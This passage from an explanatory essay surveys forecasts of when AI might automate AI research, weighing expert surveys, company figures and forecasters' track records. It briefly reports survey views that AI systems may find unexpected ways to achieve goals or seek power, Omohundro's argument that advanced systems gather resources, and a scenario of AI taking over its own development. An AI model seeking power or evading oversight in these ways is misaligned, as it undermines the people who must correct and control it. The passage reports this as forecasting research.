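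The group also tried several simpler methods. Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try, gives July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI can do give late 2027, and staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work give mid-2028. Putting METR's estimate into the group's full model gives February 2027, or somewhat later if the model must also fit an estimate for May 2026. Several of these methods depend on information from the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In the trial by Kirgis and colleagues, research taste was also the skill the agents most obviously lacked.

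Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses a less demanding milestone called "Minimal AGI", a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, which is close to human-level AI. In November 2026, he put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg. Minimal AGI might be no better at designing neural networks than a typical person, so Legg's estimate and the AI Futures forecast could both be right, or only one of them could be.

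### The doubters

Some of the disagreement is only about speed. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a reply to the AI Futures update, AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of one possibility.

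In the Cybernews poll, 52% of researchers thought that AI able to match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual work would need a fundamental breakthrough, 19% thought current methods were enough, and 22% thought such AI already existed. Genewein and colleagues mention Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's suggestion that advanced AI could be a "normal technology", with effects about as large as those of the internet and slow enough for societies to adapt. Their claim is mainly about effects on society, so it could be true even if AI systems were designing better minds in a few laboratories.

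Opinion also depends on where people work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers mostly agreed that AI would get better at coding, mathematics and eventually AI development, and would gradually change from an assistant into an autonomous developer. Their predictions diverged after that, with academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Company researchers see unreleased models and know how much AI helps them. But they have also chosen to work where people expect rapid progress, and often profit from that expectation, so it is hard to say which group is better placed to judge.

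The possibility of an intelligence explosion is not a fringe concern, despite scepticism about it. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The September 2026 paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues) has Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki among its co-authors.

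### How much the dates are worth

Small changes in a question can move forecasts by decades. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of beating people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of beating them in every occupation only by 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together. The newest round has a similar gap, between 2042 and 2098. Grace and colleagues also found that the date for a 50% chance was 34 years away when they named a year and asked for a probability, but 17 years away when they named a probability and asked for a year.

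Averaging many guesses can cancel out individual errors, but not an error that the question's wording causes in everyone. Grace and colleagues cite an extreme case in which two versions of a question about existential risk from AI led college graduates to estimates almost a million times apart. Researchers may be less easily swayed, but AI Impacts has no second wording of the question behind the 10% figure for "vastly better" machines, so we don't know how much the wording affected it.

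In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues resurveyed researchers who had answered the 2016 survey (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). The respondents' combined even-odds date for reaching the goal had moved from 2062 to 2076, despite three more years of progress. Since then, the dates in the main survey have moved steadily earlier.

Forecasts of AI progress have a mixed record so far. Forecasters in one survey were about right on AI's benchmark scores for 2025 but underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI scientists, economists and successful forecasters expected the best score on a hard programming test to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one version of the test soon after the survey closed, according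 to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

The AI Futures Project has been wrong in both directions. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI taking over its own development during 2027. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to 75%. By then the group had moved its forecast for superintelligence to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. In April 2026 it brought forward its dates for automated coding by more than a year. In August, less than three months before the jump to 2027, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said the group's forecasts had hardly changed.

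The group deserves credit for grading itself in public and for updating its forecasts on new evidence. Still, if one report about one company can move a date this much earlier, another could move it later. Mowshowitz has a different criticism. He argues that forecasters should not have needed METR's report, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already said how quickly they were moving. Small errors about the rate of progress also compound, so it seems reasonable to treat the recent forecasts as good evidence that a capable AI designer could exist within a few years, but not to rely on them for the exact year.

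### Few people ask about the design

Almost all these forecasts are about when AI will outperform people at some kind of work. They do not cover whether it will hold more in mind at once, keep to its plans better, or continue learning after its release.

The 2023 AI Impacts survey addressed the question slightly more directly by asking how likely some leading AI systems in 2043 were to have each of eleven traits, related to matters such as capability, predictability and trustworthiness. For example, 82% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and 81% that they would be able to talk like a human expert on most topics. The only trait that the median respondent considered less likely than not was taking actions to attain power. Omohundro argues that most advanced systems will gather resources whatever their goals, so these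 researchers were evidently less sure of this than he is.

In the same survey, only 20% of researchers gave better than even odds that users in 2028 would be able to know an AI system's true reasons for a choice. This is relevant to whether designers will keep reasoning readable, but respondents were thinking about systems built by people and had not yet seen today's reasoning models.

*Futures with Digital Minds*, a 2025 survey, collects forecasts from experts including David Chalmers, Anders Sandberg and Peter Salib. It defines digital minds as computer systems capable of subjective experience. This definition doesn't specify cognitive capacity, since a machine could have experiences with either a tiny working memory or an enormous one.

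A forecast about what tasks AI will be able to do constrains its design a little. If AI beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028, then whatever makes today's agents abandon good ideas or reorder unsellable stock will no longer matter much. But designers might have either removed the weakness or worked around it, such as by using better notes or having several copies check each other's work. Either approach would satisfy the AI Futures definition, and the AI could still confuse similar items in memory as long as it did so less often than the best people.

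Researchers could ask engineers directly whether the leading model of 2030 will change its weights while in use, or how many similar, constantly changing facts it will be able to track without writing them down. Unlike predictions of when superintelligence will arrive, the answers would depend mostly on things that engineers and memory researchers know about, and anyone could check them in 2030. It would also help to ask whether a person or an AI system will have made the design decision.
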